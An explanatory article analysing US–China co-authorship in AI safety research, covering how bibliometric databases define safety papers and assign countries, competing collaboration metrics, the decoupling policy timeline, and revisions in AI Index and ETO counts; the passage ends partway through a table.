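# US–China co-authorship in AI safety research during technological decoupling

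## What counts as a joint US–China safety paper, and what is decoupling?

AI safety research is technical work on preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems, and the United States and China publish more of it than any other country. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks technical publishing, counted 11,829 English-language articles on the subject from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American institution, and 6,772 with at least one at a Chinese institution. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that researchers in the two countries collaborate more than those in any other pair of countries, both on safety topics and on AI in general. Both governments have restricted the movement of technology, money and people between the two countries, a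 process that commentators usually call technological decoupling.

How US–China co-authorship on AI safety has changed depends a good deal on definitions. People disagree about which papers concern safety, and common measures of collaboration can show opposite trends in the same data.

### Safety, robustness and alignment

Bucknall and colleagues limit technical AI safety to research in computer science, engineering, mathematics and similar fields that aims to make AI systems safer, which excludes law and policy. A typical example is *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a review of 112 papers on safety cases, the structured arguments developers use to try to show that a system is safe enough to use. Robustness is a narrower idea. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international meeting in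 Singapore, defines a robust system as one that keeps behaving as its developers intended on unfamiliar inputs and on inputs designed to make it fail. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) surveys robustness in AI agents, systems that act as well as answer, and treats it as often necessary for safety but not sufficient, since a system can reliably do harmful things. Alignment means making a system pursue what its developers or users intend. The Singapore agenda notes that most alignment work deals only with behaviour, because scientists do not know what goals, if any, today's systems have. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that people who disagree about alignment often disagree about which object they are trying to align, not just what properties it should have.

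The documentation of ETO's *Merged Academic Corpus* describes how ETO uses a statistical classifier to find safety research among more than 280 million scholarly articles, which are too many to sort by hand. ETO staff defined safety research to include robustness, misspecification (giving a system the wrong objective), unwanted bias, explainability and value alignment. They then read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant or not. Other researchers marked 256 of these again, and the two readings agreed in 75% of cases. ETO trained the classifier on the labelled articles and 15,000 unlabelled AI articles.

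On the articles that ETO held back for validation, the classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. So roughly a quarter of the papers it tagged as safety research were not safety research in the annotators' judgement, and it missed about a fifth of the papers that were. Errors of this size distort the count of safety papers more than the trend, provided that they stay about the same from year to year. They may not, because 69 of the 83 rules that ETO used to train the classifier match keywords, text patterns or dates, so a change in the field's vocabulary could shift the count without any change in what people study.

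*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), by contrast, treats safety and ethics as separate literatures and identifies safety papers with search terms such as "loss of control", "reward hacking" and "distributional shift". A joint paper on biased face recognition fits ETO's definition of safety but would probably count as ethics under this scheme. Two datasets could therefore give different totals for joint safety papers without either being wrong.

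### How a paper gets its countries

Databases assign papers to countries by the institutions that the authors list, not by nationality. The documentation of ETO's *Country AI Activity Metrics* gives the example of an invented professor, Jane Smith. A paper that lists her at the University of Texas counts for the United States, even if she later moves to the University of Tokyo. Her papers after the move count for Japan, even if she was born and raised in Chicago. By the same rule, a paper by a Chinese citizen at Stanford and a colleague in California is not a joint US–China paper, and an American professor's papers from Tsinghua University in Beijing count for China.

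A joint US–China paper, then, is one whose authors include at least one person at an institution in each country. When a paper involves several countries, ETO counts it once for every pair of them. The documentation of ETO's *Cross-Border Tech Research Metrics* gives four examples:

| Authors' institutions | What ETO counts |
| --- | --- |
| New York University | no joint paper |
| New York University, Oxford | one for US–UK |
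| New York University, Harvard, Oxford | one for US–UK |
| New York University, Oxford, Peking University | one each for US–UK, US–China and China–UK |

Adding up the country pairs does not give the number of papers, because one paper can count toward several pairs. In the last row, a single article appears three times. Bucknall and colleagues give the same warning about their chart of the foreign co-authors of American safety papers. A paper with authors from n countries counts toward n(n − 1)/2 pairs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people at Berkeley, Anthropic, Tsinghua and Huawei. If a database treats all the contributors as authors, that one document adds a joint paper to 78 country pairs. It is a research agenda and reports no experiment run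 jointly by an American and a Chinese laboratory, but it counts as much as a paper that does. Bucknall and colleagues' study of US–China cooperation does not count as a joint paper, because none of its authors lists a Chinese institution.

ETO's corpus allows an author several affiliations on one paper, so under the rule as written, one person with posts in both countries could write a joint paper alone. Hong Kong has its own country code, and ETO warns that special administrative regions may appear separately from the states they belong to, in which case a paper by Berkeley and a Hong Kong university would not count as US–China. ETO also drops any country pair with fewer than 25 joint papers in a year, because errors in matching authors to countries make counts that small unreliable. US–China collaboration in AI as a whole is well above that threshold, but smaller pairs in a field the size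 of AI safety can drop out of the data one year and return the next. Data for the most recent years are always incomplete.

ETO's *Research Almanac* covers only articles with an English title or abstract, partly because Chinese policies have made it hard for ETO to obtain data on Chinese-language publications. It therefore undercounts Chinese research. Joint US–China papers are presumably mostly in English, so the missing articles are mainly ones without American co-authors, and any figure based on the Almanac for the joint share of Chinese research is likely to be too high.

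### Counts, shares and intensity

Three measures of collaboration recur in the literature. The simplest is the number of joint papers. Another is the share of joint papers in a larger set. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), for instance, divides the internationally co-authored papers in each branch of AI by all the papers in that branch. For a pair of countries, the larger set can be either country's output, and the choice makes a large difference to the share.

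Collaboration intensity avoids the choice by using both countries' output at once:

intensity = joint papers ÷ √(American papers × Chinese papers)

The expression under the division sign is the geometric mean of the two countries' outputs. In *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) says it prefers this to an ordinary average because a very productive country would dominate an ordinary average. If one country publishes 100 papers and the other 10,000, the ordinary average is 5,050 and the geometric mean is 1,000.

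ASPI changes both the numerator and the denominator of the plain formula. In the numerator, it weights each joint paper by the make-up of its author list, so a paper by one American and one Australian adds more to the US–Australia total than a paper by the same two people and three Germans. In the denominator, it calculates each country's total output by fractional counting, which splits the credit for an international paper among the countries involved, whereas ETO counts the paper in full for each. ASPI's intensity figures are therefore not directly comparable with figures computed from ETO's counts.

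Suppose the United States and China each publish 100 papers on a subject, and 10 of these are joint. Some years later, each country publishes 400, and 20 are joint. The number of joint papers has doubled, but intensity has halved, from 10/100 = 0.10 to 20/400 = 0.05. Now suppose instead that only Chinese output grew to 400, while American output stayed at 100 and the number of joint papers again doubled to 20.

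| | At the start | Both countries grow | Only China grows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American papers | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| Chinese papers | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Joint papers | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Joint share of American papers | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| Joint share of Chinese papers | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Intensity | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

In the last column, the share of American papers with Chinese co-authors has doubled, the share of Chinese papers with American co-authors has halved, and intensity has not changed. All three measures are correct. Real data show a similar pattern. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), which analyses 496,577 AI papers from 1990 to 2021, finds that American papers increasingly include Chinese co-authors, while the Chinese rate of collaboration with the United States has fallen slightly since 2017.

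Safety research has also grown unevenly, by 66% in the United States and 365% in China between 2019 and 2024, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory. If those figures measure growth in yearly output, American output multiplied by 1.66 and Chinese output by 4.65, and the geometric mean of the two factors is about 2.8. Joint safety papers would have had to nearly triple to keep their intensity constant, so if they had only doubled, their intensity would have fallen.

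To test whether countries collaborate more or less than chance would predict, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, compare the actual network of AI co-authorship with randomised networks that preserve, on average, each country's total number of collaborations and of partners. They use an example from 2021 to show why raw counts can mislead. France wrote 198 AI papers with Italy and 52 with Tunisia, but its tie with Tunisia was closer, because the 52 papers made up almost 15% of Tunisia's collaborations, while the 198 made up only about 5% of Italy's. They find that US–China joint papers increased in number but fell further below the number expected by chance.

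Sources disagree about how to interpret a falling ratio. ASPI takes the recent drop in its US–China figures as a sign that policies to protect research are having an effect. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) points instead to China's purely domestic output, which has grown so fast that the internationally co-authored share of its papers falls even if nobody withdraws from a collaboration. Both explanations can hold at once. The ratio falls when a Berkeley professor drops a partner in Beijing, and also when a new department in Wuhan publishes without foreign partners. Separating the two explanations takes other evidence, such as the timing of a policy or a comparison with countries it did not affect.

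### Decoupling and its dates

Bateman (2022), in *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, distinguishes two senses of decoupling. The strong sense is a complete technological break between the two countries, which only a few people advocate. Bateman adopts the weaker sense, a partial reduction of interdependence through export controls, divestment orders, visa bans, sanctions, tariffs and similar measures. He counts know-how and people as part of technology along with goods, so his definition covers joint research.

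ASPI says that research itself is decoupling when co-authorship falls. This makes it hard to ask whether decoupling has reduced co-authorship, because the answer is yes by definition. It is clearer to use "decoupling" only for the deliberate measures, which may or may not have changed co-authorship.

Most of the American measures below work through the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods, software or technology. The dates of the chip controls come from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), those of several earlier steps from *US Restrictions Timeline*, and those of the Japanese and Dutch rules from Caixin Global (2025).

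- 2018: The US Justice Department began the China Initiative, which ran until 2022.
- October 2018: The United States restricted trade with the chipmaker Fujian Jinhua.
- May 2019: The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List.
- January 2020: Washington pressed the Netherlands to block sales of ASML's advanced chipmaking machines to China.
- May 2020: The Commerce Department extended its Huawei controls to foreign-made chips.
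- May 2020: A presidential proclamation barred some Chinese graduate students and researchers from entry.
- December 2020: The chipmaker SMIC and dozens of other Chinese firms joined the Entity List.
- April to November 2021: Three more rounds of listings covered fields from supercomputing to quantum computing.
- October 2022: The United States imposed controls on advanced chips and the equipment to make them.
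- July 2023: Japan's controls on chipmaking equipment took effect.
- September 2023: The Netherlands began to require licences for some chipmaking equipment.
- October 2023: The United States tightened the chip controls and listed more Chinese AI organisations.
- December 2024: The Commerce Department listed 140 more organisations.
- December 2024: China opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia.
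- December 2024: The two governments renewed their science agreement with a narrower scope.
- March 2025: The Commerce Department listed 42 more Chinese organisations.
- August 2025: The United States eased its limits on one Nvidia chip and one AMD chip for China.
- September 2025: Washington extended the Entity List to subsidiaries, adding more than 20,000 companies by The Wire China's (2025) account.
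- November 2025: Washington suspended that extension until November 2026.

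## Has US–China co-authorship in AI as a whole fallen?

According to the most complete count, American and Chinese researchers wrote slightly more AI papers together in 2021 than in 2020, and about four times as many as in 2010. Joint papers have probably become a smaller share of the field since then, because the rest of it has grown faster. The decline is clearer in science and technology more broadly, where most analysts date its start to between 2017 and 2019.

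Two of the series below come from the AI Index, the yearly statistical report of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* and the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* give different totals for the same year. A third series comes from ETO's online tracker. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think*, published in January 2026, gives a count of joint papers at one large conference. The last series, from ASPI's November 2025 study, covers 74 technologies, not just AI.

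| Source | Papers covered | Years | Counting method | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford HAI, 2022 edition | AI, English only | 2010–2021 | one per country pair | 9,660 in 2021, down from over 10,000 in 2020 |
| Stanford HAI, 2023 edition | AI, English and Chinese | 2010–2021 | one per country pair | 10,470 in 2021, up 2.1% on 2020 |
| ETO tracker | AI, mostly English | 2020–2021 | one per country pair | up about 3% |
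| WIRED | papers at the NeurIPS conference | 2024–2025 | script that searches author lists for institutions | 134, then 141 |
| ASPI | 74 technologies | 2005–2024 | weighted by the make-up of the author list | peak in 2019, then a fall |

### Why the figures for 2021 disagree

Some newspapers reported a fall when the 2022 edition of the AI Index came out. South China Morning Post's *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war* (2022) reported that joint papers fell from more than 10,000 in 2020 to 9,660 in 2021. *China and the United States* (2022), a news article from Stanford HAI, which produces the Index, put the peak in 2019. Raymond Perrault, co-chair of the Index's steering committee, said it was unclear whether the dip came from a lag in the data, a temporary disruption or something more fundamental. Joint papers between most other countries had also dipped slightly,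 which US–China tension would not explain.

Most of the dip was probably due to a lag in the data. In a footnote to the 2022 edition, the editors had warned that their 2021 counts might be too low because databases take time to collect the details of new publications. A year later, Stanford HAI put the 2021 figure at 10,470 and reported growth of 2.1% on 2020, which implies about 10,250 joint papers for 2020. The 2020 figure had therefore hardly changed between editions, but the 2021 figure had grown by about 800 papers, which turned a fall into a rise. The editors explained that capturing a year's publications can take until the middle of the next year, so they ended the 2023 edition's series at 2021 again.

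The rise of about 3% in ETO's tracker fits this explanation. ETO first released the tracker in August 2022, five months after the AI Index that showed a fall, so more of the 2021 papers had reached the databases. The agreement between 2.1% and 3% is weaker confirmation than it looks. Stanford HAI got its data from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and ETO is a CSET project. Both used CSET's merged collection of papers and its method for identifying those about AI. The earlier AI Index and ETO's tracker differed mainly because one used an earlier reading of the same data.

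CSET also changed what it counted, so publishing lag does not explain the whole increase. For the 2023 edition, it began using keywords to find AI papers in Chinese. The world total for 2021 rose from 334,497 papers to about 496,000, and the total for 2010 rose from 162,444 to about 200,000. Lag is unlikely to explain the 2010 increase, because papers from that year should already have been in the databases by early 2022. Stanford HAI also lowered its estimate of the growth in joint US–China papers since 2010 from five times to roughly four, even though the 2021 number was higher, so the 2010 figure for joint papers seems to have risen too.

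Comparing the two editions' figures for papers published in 2021, pair by pair, gives some idea of how much these counts can change.

| Country pair | 2022 edition | 2023 edition | Revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US–China | 9,660 | 10,470 | +8% |
| UK–China | 3,560 | 4,130 | +16% |
| US–UK | 3,340 | 4,040 | +21% |
| China–Australia | 2,630 | 2,800 | +6% |
| US–Germany | 2,440 | 3,420 | +40% |
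| US–Australia | 2,160 | 2,610 | +21% |
| US–France | 1,420 | 1,830 | +29% |

Chinese-language papers can explain little of the increase in the US–Germany figure, which grew the most. Most of that revision must come from late records or better matching of authors to countries. The US–China figure grew less than almost any other, so it went from 2.7 to 2.5 times the UK–China figure, the next largest. The 8% revision is larger than the 2% or 3% change that people were trying to detect, so a difference of a few percent in the latest year of a new edition is weak evidence of a real change.

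Shares changed even more between editions. The 2022 edition put joint US–China papers at 2.9% of the world's AI papers for 2021, and the 2023 edition put them at 2.1% for the same year. The share fell because CSET added Chinese-language papers, few of which can have American co-authors, and these increased the total much more than the number of joint papers.

Later editions of the AI Index make it even harder to build one long series. Stanford HAI's *2024 AI Index Report* (2024) put the world's AI publications at about 88,000 in 2010 and more than 240,000 in 2022, up 1.1% from 2021. That implies a little under 240,000 for 2021, less than half the previous edition's figure for that year. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (2024), a US federal agency, uses a still narrower count, limited to journal articles and selected conference proceedings. It attributes 12,642 AI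 articles to the United States, 10% of the world's, in a series that runs to 2022. By CSET's broader definition, US–China co-authored papers alone came to more than 80% of that US total.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) also revises its figures. According to the documentation for its *Country Activity Tracker*, staff update the data at least once a quarter, and they made major revisions in November 2023 and October 2025 after changes to the underlying collection of papers. The tracker's downloadable files give a yearly count for each pair of countries, both for AI as a whole and for AI safety, and mark whether ETO considers each year materially complete. Anyone following the trend past 2021 should ignore the years marked incomplete and compare years within a single version of the files, because figures taken from the tracker in 2022 and 2026 come from different datasets.

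These sources show at most that joint US–China AI papers grew fast for a decade and then levelled off at around 10,000 a year. Joint papers grew 2.1% in 2021, their slowest growth since 2010. Stanford HAI found that AI journal articles, the largest category of AI publications, grew 14.8% in the same year. The number of joint papers therefore did not fall, but their share of all AI papers probably did.

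### Papers at NeurIPS in 2024 and 2025

More recent counts cover NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Will Knight, a reporter at WIRED, downloaded the papers and used a script written by Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, to search their author fields for American and Chinese institutions. He found 134 joint papers in 2024 and 141 in 2025, and described the level of collaboration as fairly constant. The conference grew faster than the number of joint papers, so their share of the total fell.

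| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All papers | 4,497 | 5,290 | +17.6% |
| Joint US–China papers | 134 | 141 | +5.2% |
| Joint share | 2.98% | 2.67% | −0.31 points |

The number of joint papers rose, but their share of the conference's papers fell slightly. For the share to hold steady, the 2025 conference would have needed about 158 joint papers, 17 more than Knight found. If a paper had the same probability of being joint in both years, about 2.8%, a difference in share at least this large would occur by chance about one time in three. Two years of data from one conference are too little to establish a trend in either direction.

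The automated method also adds some doubt. Knight built a way to open the report behind each result and checked as many reports as he could by hand, but he warned that AI models make "surprisingly stupid mistakes" even when they are doing well. Company laboratories are a likely source of error. Microsoft, for example, does research in both countries, so an author who lists only the company's name could be assigned to the wrong one. If the method missed 17 joint papers in 2025 that it would have found in 2024, that would be enough to produce the whole dip.

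Much of the growth at NeurIPS may have come from papers without American authors. KrASIA reports that researchers submitted 21,575 papers in 2025, 38% more than the year before, and that Chinese institutions were among the largest sources. Tsinghua University was the most common affiliation among authors of accepted papers. More papers without American authors would lower the share with both US and Chinese authors, even if every existing partnership continued.

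Author lists also miss a good deal of exchange, because researchers can use each other's work without writing papers together. Among the 2025 papers, Knight found 292 by authors at Chinese institutions that featured the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers invented. Of those, 106 made significant use of Meta's Llama models. Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, appeared in 63 papers with authors at American organisations.

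### The fall across other technologies

ASPI found a clearer decline across a much wider range of research, using more than 7 million Web of Science papers on 74 technologies. The weighted volume of US–China collaboration grew for decades, peaked in 2019 and has fallen since, although the United States is still China's largest research partner. Corrected for the growth in both countries' output, collaboration is moving back toward its 2005 level. The share of China's international collaborations that involved American scientists fell from nearly half in 2016 to slightly more than a quarter by the time of the study.

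That last figure is a share of China's foreign partnerships, so it falls when China gains other partners as well as when it loses American ones. If China kept 100 collaborations with Americans while its collaborations with everyone else rose from 100 to 300, the American share would fall from half to a quarter. ASPI's data show both changes. Work with Americans declined in absolute terms after 2019, and other countries moved up the ranking of China's most intensive partners. Between 2005 and 2024, counting each EU country separately, Saudi Arabia rose from 46th to eighth, Belarus from 41st to 20th and Iran from 35th to 25th.

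Other Western countries show different trends. The intensity of British collaboration with China levelled off from 2021, and New Zealand's has also plateaued. Italy's collaboration with China has deepened steadily since the early 2010s, which ASPI's analysts link to the strain on Italian research budgets after the European debt crisis.

The ASPI study shows very little about AI alone, because ASPI published no separate AI figure with it. Co-authorship in AI could have fallen with the average of the 74 technologies, or it could have risen while materials science or biotechnology pulled the average down. There is some reason to think AI differs. Japanese government analysts found that joint US–China research in all fields fell 5% in 2021, while international collaboration in general rose 7%. ETO compared these figures with its own tracker, in which joint US–China AI papers rose about 3% that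 year. ETO's staff noted that the two datasets may not match exactly, and the AI Index revisions show that a change of a few percent in one year is unreliable.

ASPI's findings may also be a poor guide to AI because of what Web of Science covers. Its core collection consists of journals, books and selected conference proceedings, and leaves out papers that exist only as preprints, which authors post online before or without peer review. In the AI Index for 2023, conference papers made up 17% of the AI publications of 2021 and repository submissions another 13%. If joint work in AI tends to appear first at conferences or in repositories, a database built around journals will pick it up late or miss it.

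Two studies of science as a whole found that US–China co-authorship began to fall at about the same time as in ASPI's data. Scientific American reports an analysis in which the proportion of China's papers written with US researchers fell 6.4% between its peak in 2017 and 2023, the largest decline for any partner country. That drop was the main reason why the internationally co-authored share of China's papers fell by 7.2% from its 2018 peak of 26.6%, or roughly 110,000 articles. The number of internationally co-authored articles still rose, because China's total nearly doubled to 759,000. It reached at least about 147,000, whether the 7.2% is a relative fall or a fall in percentage points.

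Kitajima and Okamura (2023), in *Evolving landscape of US-China science collaboration*, used a measure that behaves in much the same way. For each pair of countries they took the number of joint papers, divided it by the number of papers that involved either country, and subtracted the result from one to get a distance:

distance = 1 − (joint papers ÷ papers involving either country)

Two countries that wrote every paper together would have a distance of 0, and two that never collaborated would have a distance of 1. In the invented example from the previous section, where each country publishes 100 papers and 10 are joint, the distance is 1 − 10/190, or about 0.947. When each publishes 400 and 20 are joint, it grows to 1 − 20/780, or about 0.974, although the number of joint papers has doubled. Kitajima and Okamura found that the United States and China converged rapidly over several decades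 and have recently begun to diverge. They found the same pattern by tracking researchers whose listed institutions change from one country to the other. They used 19 broad disciplines, including computer science, with no separate category for AI.

### What joint papers are worth

The number of joint papers matters more if they are unusually good. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues tested whether they are in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (2024), using about 5.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2021. They assigned each paper to the country of its last author, who in many fields is the head of the laboratory. An American-led paper counted as joint if it had at least one co-author in China, and a Chinese-led paper if it had at least one in the United States. This rule is stricter than the one ETO and CSET use because it excludes, for example, a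 paper with American and Chinese co-authors and a British last author.

Joint papers have larger teams, and Chinese-led ones more often have a last author at a top-100 institution, so a plain comparison of citations would mislead. The researchers therefore used coarsened exact matching, which let them compare joint papers only with other papers of the same year, team size and type of last-author affiliation. They counted citations in each paper's first two years. Chinese-led papers with American co-authors received more citations than their matches throughout the two decades. For American-led papers, having a Chinese co-author made no difference in the first decade, but it was associated with significantly more citations in the last five years of the data.

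The citation advantage of joint papers held in many checks, including when the researchers compared papers by the same last author, when they widened the definition of AI to include fields such as computer vision, and when they counted citations over five years. The advantage was larger in AI than in seven other areas of computer science, including databases and computer security. Joint papers also got into five leading AI conferences at higher rates than other papers from the same country. Reviewers at those conferences do not see the authors' names, so prestige is a less likely explanation for the higher rates. NeurIPS is one of the five, so joint papers probably make up a larger share of papers there than across AI as a whole.

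It is still hard to say whether collaboration caused the extra citations. Researchers may save their most promising projects for their best partners abroad, and matching papers on year, team size and institution cannot detect that. Comparing papers by the same last author reduces the effect of differences between laboratories, but not of differences between one laboratory's projects. A paper with authors in two countries may also be cited more because its authors have colleagues in both who know about it. AlShebli and colleagues tried to rule out home-country favouritism by removing citations to American-led papers from American papers, and citations to Chinese-led papers from Chinese ones. For an American-led paper with a Chinese co-author, this still counts every citation from China, where the co-author's colleagues are likely to be.

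The advantage differed between the two countries. American-led papers gained more from Chinese co-authors than from those in any other country the researchers examined. Chinese-led papers gained more from co-authors in India, South Korea, Australia, Britain and Canada than from Americans. AlShebli and colleagues take this as a hint that the United States may have more to lose from policies that discourage joint work, but say the question needs further research. Their data end in 2021, before the boom in large language models, and lack papers written in Chinese.

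The same study compared AI scientists who had published in one country and later from the other with similar scientists who had not moved. Those who had moved wrote far more often with co-authors from the country they had left. Of the papers by scientists who had moved from the United States to China, 54% had American co-authors, compared with 3% for similar scientists in China. Of the papers by scientists who had moved from China to the United States, 42% had Chinese co-authors, compared with 1% for similar scientists in the United States.

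Scientists who move between the United States and China often keep collaborating across the two countries for years. Among those who had moved to China, the rate of collaboration with Americans fell from 57% just after the move to about 36% ten years later. Among those who had moved to the United States, the rate of collaboration with people in China rose from 45% to 51% over the same period. The number of joint papers in any year therefore depends partly on who moved during the previous decade, and a drop in migration between the two countries could take years to affect it fully.

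## How many safety papers are written jointly, and is the number rising?

Most American AI safety papers have no foreign co-author, but China has been the largest foreign partner of American safety researchers since 2017, when it overtook the United Kingdom. Both findings are from Bucknall and colleagues, whose chart of American safety co-authorship is the most direct published evidence. The number of joint US–China safety papers probably rose until 2022, the last year in the chart. No published analysis seems to show whether it has kept rising.

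The Emerging Technology Observatory counts joint US–China safety papers in its tracker's downloadable AI safety file, but its articles on safety research rank countries and institutions without giving joint totals. Readers who rely on the articles have to estimate joint output from national totals, which change considerably from one edition to the next.

### China's place among American partners

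Bucknall and colleagues took their figures from the 2024 version of ETO's Country Activity Tracker. Their chart shows the percentage of American "co-authorship instances" in AI safety that involved each partner country each year, with the total number of American safety papers above the bars. The text ranks the partners but gives no percentages. The chart ends in 2022 because data for 2023 and 2024 were incomplete. It covers the launch of the China Initiative in 2018 and Huawei's addition to the US Entity List in 2019, and China remained the top partner through both. The chip export controls of October 2022 came too late to have much effect on that year's papers.

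China's first place among US partners is weak evidence of a close relationship, because China publishes far more safety research than Britain does. ETO counts 6,772 safety articles with Chinese authors from 2019 to 2024 and 2,471 with British ones. If Americans had chosen partners in proportion to national output, they would have written about 2.7 papers with Chinese colleagues for every one with British colleagues. China would still rank first at a ratio of 1.1, even though Americans would then be working with Chinese researchers much less than expected.

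The year in which China overtook Britain is also less certain than it looks, because the field was small in 2017. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that the world published about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, that yearly output grew 315% over the period, and that 40% of the articles had American authors. If growth was steady, the world published roughly 2,200 safety articles in 2017, and perhaps 900 of them had American authors. One percentage point of American output would then be about nine papers, and a two-point lead for China would be 18. About a quarter of the articles tagged as safety research in the dataset are something else, so another version of the data could easily put the change in 2016 or 2018. China's lead in every year from 2017 to 2022 is harder to explain as noise.

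The number of joint papers probably rose between 2017 and 2022, though a ranking alone cannot show this. World output of safety research slightly more than quadrupled over that period, on the same estimate. Even if American output only doubled, the share with Chinese co-authors would have had to halve to keep the number of joint papers flat, while China remained the largest partner. Joint papers in AI as a whole also kept growing for most of those years. Joint safety papers could still have declined before 2022, but only if the trend in safety research was very different from the trend in the wider field.

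### How many papers could be joint?

Every joint paper appears in both countries' totals, so those totals put limits on the number of joint papers. The table gives ETO's totals for the United States, China and several other countries. The most-cited papers are the top tenth of each year's safety articles by citations.

| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Of which most cited | Share most cited |
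| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 11,829 | 1,643 | 14% |
| China | 6,772 | 916 | 14% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 264 | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 313 | 13% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 209 | 14% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 230 | 19% |
| Singapore | at most 931 | 165 | at least 17% |

Singapore ranks seventh for highly cited articles but is outside the top ten for total articles, so it must have published no more than Japan, which is tenth with 931. Chinese safety papers are about as likely as American ones to be among the most cited, although American papers average more citations (48.1 against 35.5). Part of this similarity may come from joint papers, which count for both countries. Nobody seems to have published figures that exclude them.

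At most 6,772 papers could be joint, if every Chinese safety paper had an American co-author. The limit is lower if most American safety papers still had no foreign co-author in 2024, as in the earlier finding. In that case, at most about 5,900 of the 11,829 American papers had a co-author in any foreign country, and China was only one of those countries.

The rate of joint US–China work in AI as a whole gives a rough benchmark for safety research. American and Chinese articles make up 21% and 12% of ETO's safety articles, which implies a world total of about 56,000 for the six years. Joint US–China papers made up 2.9% of English-language AI papers in 2021, by the earlier of the two AI Index estimates. At that rate, there would be about 1,600 joint safety papers, or 270 a year, making up 14% of American safety papers and 24% of Chinese ones. The geometric mean of the two national totals is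 about 8,950, so collaboration intensity would be about 0.18.

These figures assume that safety researchers collaborate across the two countries as much as other AI researchers do, which a count would have to test. They mainly indicate the order of magnitude, which is probably hundreds of joint papers a year rather than thousands. One reason to expect fewer than 270 is that Americans in the field had relatively fewer possible Chinese partners. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, an update of its earlier article, found that Chinese authors were less prevalent in safety research than in AI research overall.

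Carnegie Mellon University published the most AI safety articles in 2019–2024, with 646, followed by Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494, according to ETO. Tsinghua and the Academy together account for up to 16% of Chinese safety articles, while the two most productive American universities, Carnegie Mellon and MIT, account for at most 9% of American ones. Joint safety research may therefore depend on fewer Chinese institutions than American ones.

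### Why the totals keep changing

ETO has published three sets of estimates for safety research, each covering six years and starting a year later than the one before. The American total is much less stable across them than the Chinese one. Where ETO gave only a percentage, the number of articles in the table is calculated from it, and the last world total is calculated from the two countries' shares.

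| Source | Years | World total | American articles | Chinese articles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ETO, first article | 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | about 12,000 (40%) | about 3,600 (12%) |
| ETO, update | 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | about 13,500 (30%) | about 5,400 (12%) |
| ETO, Research Almanac | 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 11,829 (21%) | 6,772 (12%) |

The Chinese share was 12% every time, while the American share fell by almost half. Faster growth elsewhere can account for some of that fall, but not for the drop of about 1,700 in the number of American articles between the last two rows. Moving the window from 2018–2023 to 2019–2024 drops one early year and adds 2024, when American output was 66% above its 2019 level, so the total should have gone up. ETO must have revised the figures for earlier years, either by removing papers from the safety category or by changing how it matches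 papers to countries.

The chart by Bucknall and colleagues uses data from before the Emerging Technology Observatory's major revision of its tracker in October 2025. The Observatory updated the tracker again in December 2025. If the October revision removed mostly papers that were never about safety, and few of those had foreign co-authors, the share of American safety papers with Chinese co-authors would be higher in the new data than in the chart. If it removed papers because their authors' affiliations had gone missing, the share could be lower.

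Missing affiliations particularly distort counts of joint papers. ETO warns that some articles have no information on the authors' countries. An article with none drops out of every total, which changes the joint share of the remaining papers little. But when only the American or only the Chinese affiliation is missing, a joint paper is counted as domestic. If the database lacked the American affiliation on 10% of joint papers and, independently, the Chinese affiliation on 10%, it would recognise only 81% of them as joint (0.9 × 0.9), although it would still count 90% for each country. Collaboration would therefore appear to rise if records improved over time and to fall if they got worse.

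Errors in deciding which papers are about safety matter less, provided they affect joint papers and other papers alike. At the error rates ETO measured for its classifier, about 731 of every 1,000 joint papers tagged as safety research would be on the subject. Those 731 would be 79.8% of the true total, which would be about 916. False positives and missed papers largely cancel out, so the count would be about 9% too high. They would cancel less fully if joint papers clustered in topics that the classifier handles badly.

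ETO calls its definition of safety research "very broad". The prominent clusters in its first article included data poisoning and gender bias, and a joint paper on either counts the same as one on whether a model would resist being shut down.

### China's safety papers with other countries

Bucknall and colleagues charted only the partners of American researchers, so their paper doesn't show how often Chinese safety researchers work with colleagues in Britain, Canada, Australia, Germany or Singapore. ETO's file on AI safety includes such pairs of countries, but only for years in which they published at least 25 joint papers. AI Supremacy Index's *Data Processing*, the documentation of an unsigned project that ranks countries on AI and uses ETO's data, lists 181 rows for AI safety and 10,569 for AI as a whole from 2015 to 2025. The safety rows average about 16 country pairs a year, while there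 are 45 possible pairs among the ten countries that publish the most safety research.

Smaller countries appear in the file only if they work with China unusually often. The table shows what share of each country's average yearly safety articles (its total divided by six) would need a Chinese co-author to reach 25.

| Country | Average safety articles a year | Share needed to reach 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
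| United States | 1,972 | 1.3% |
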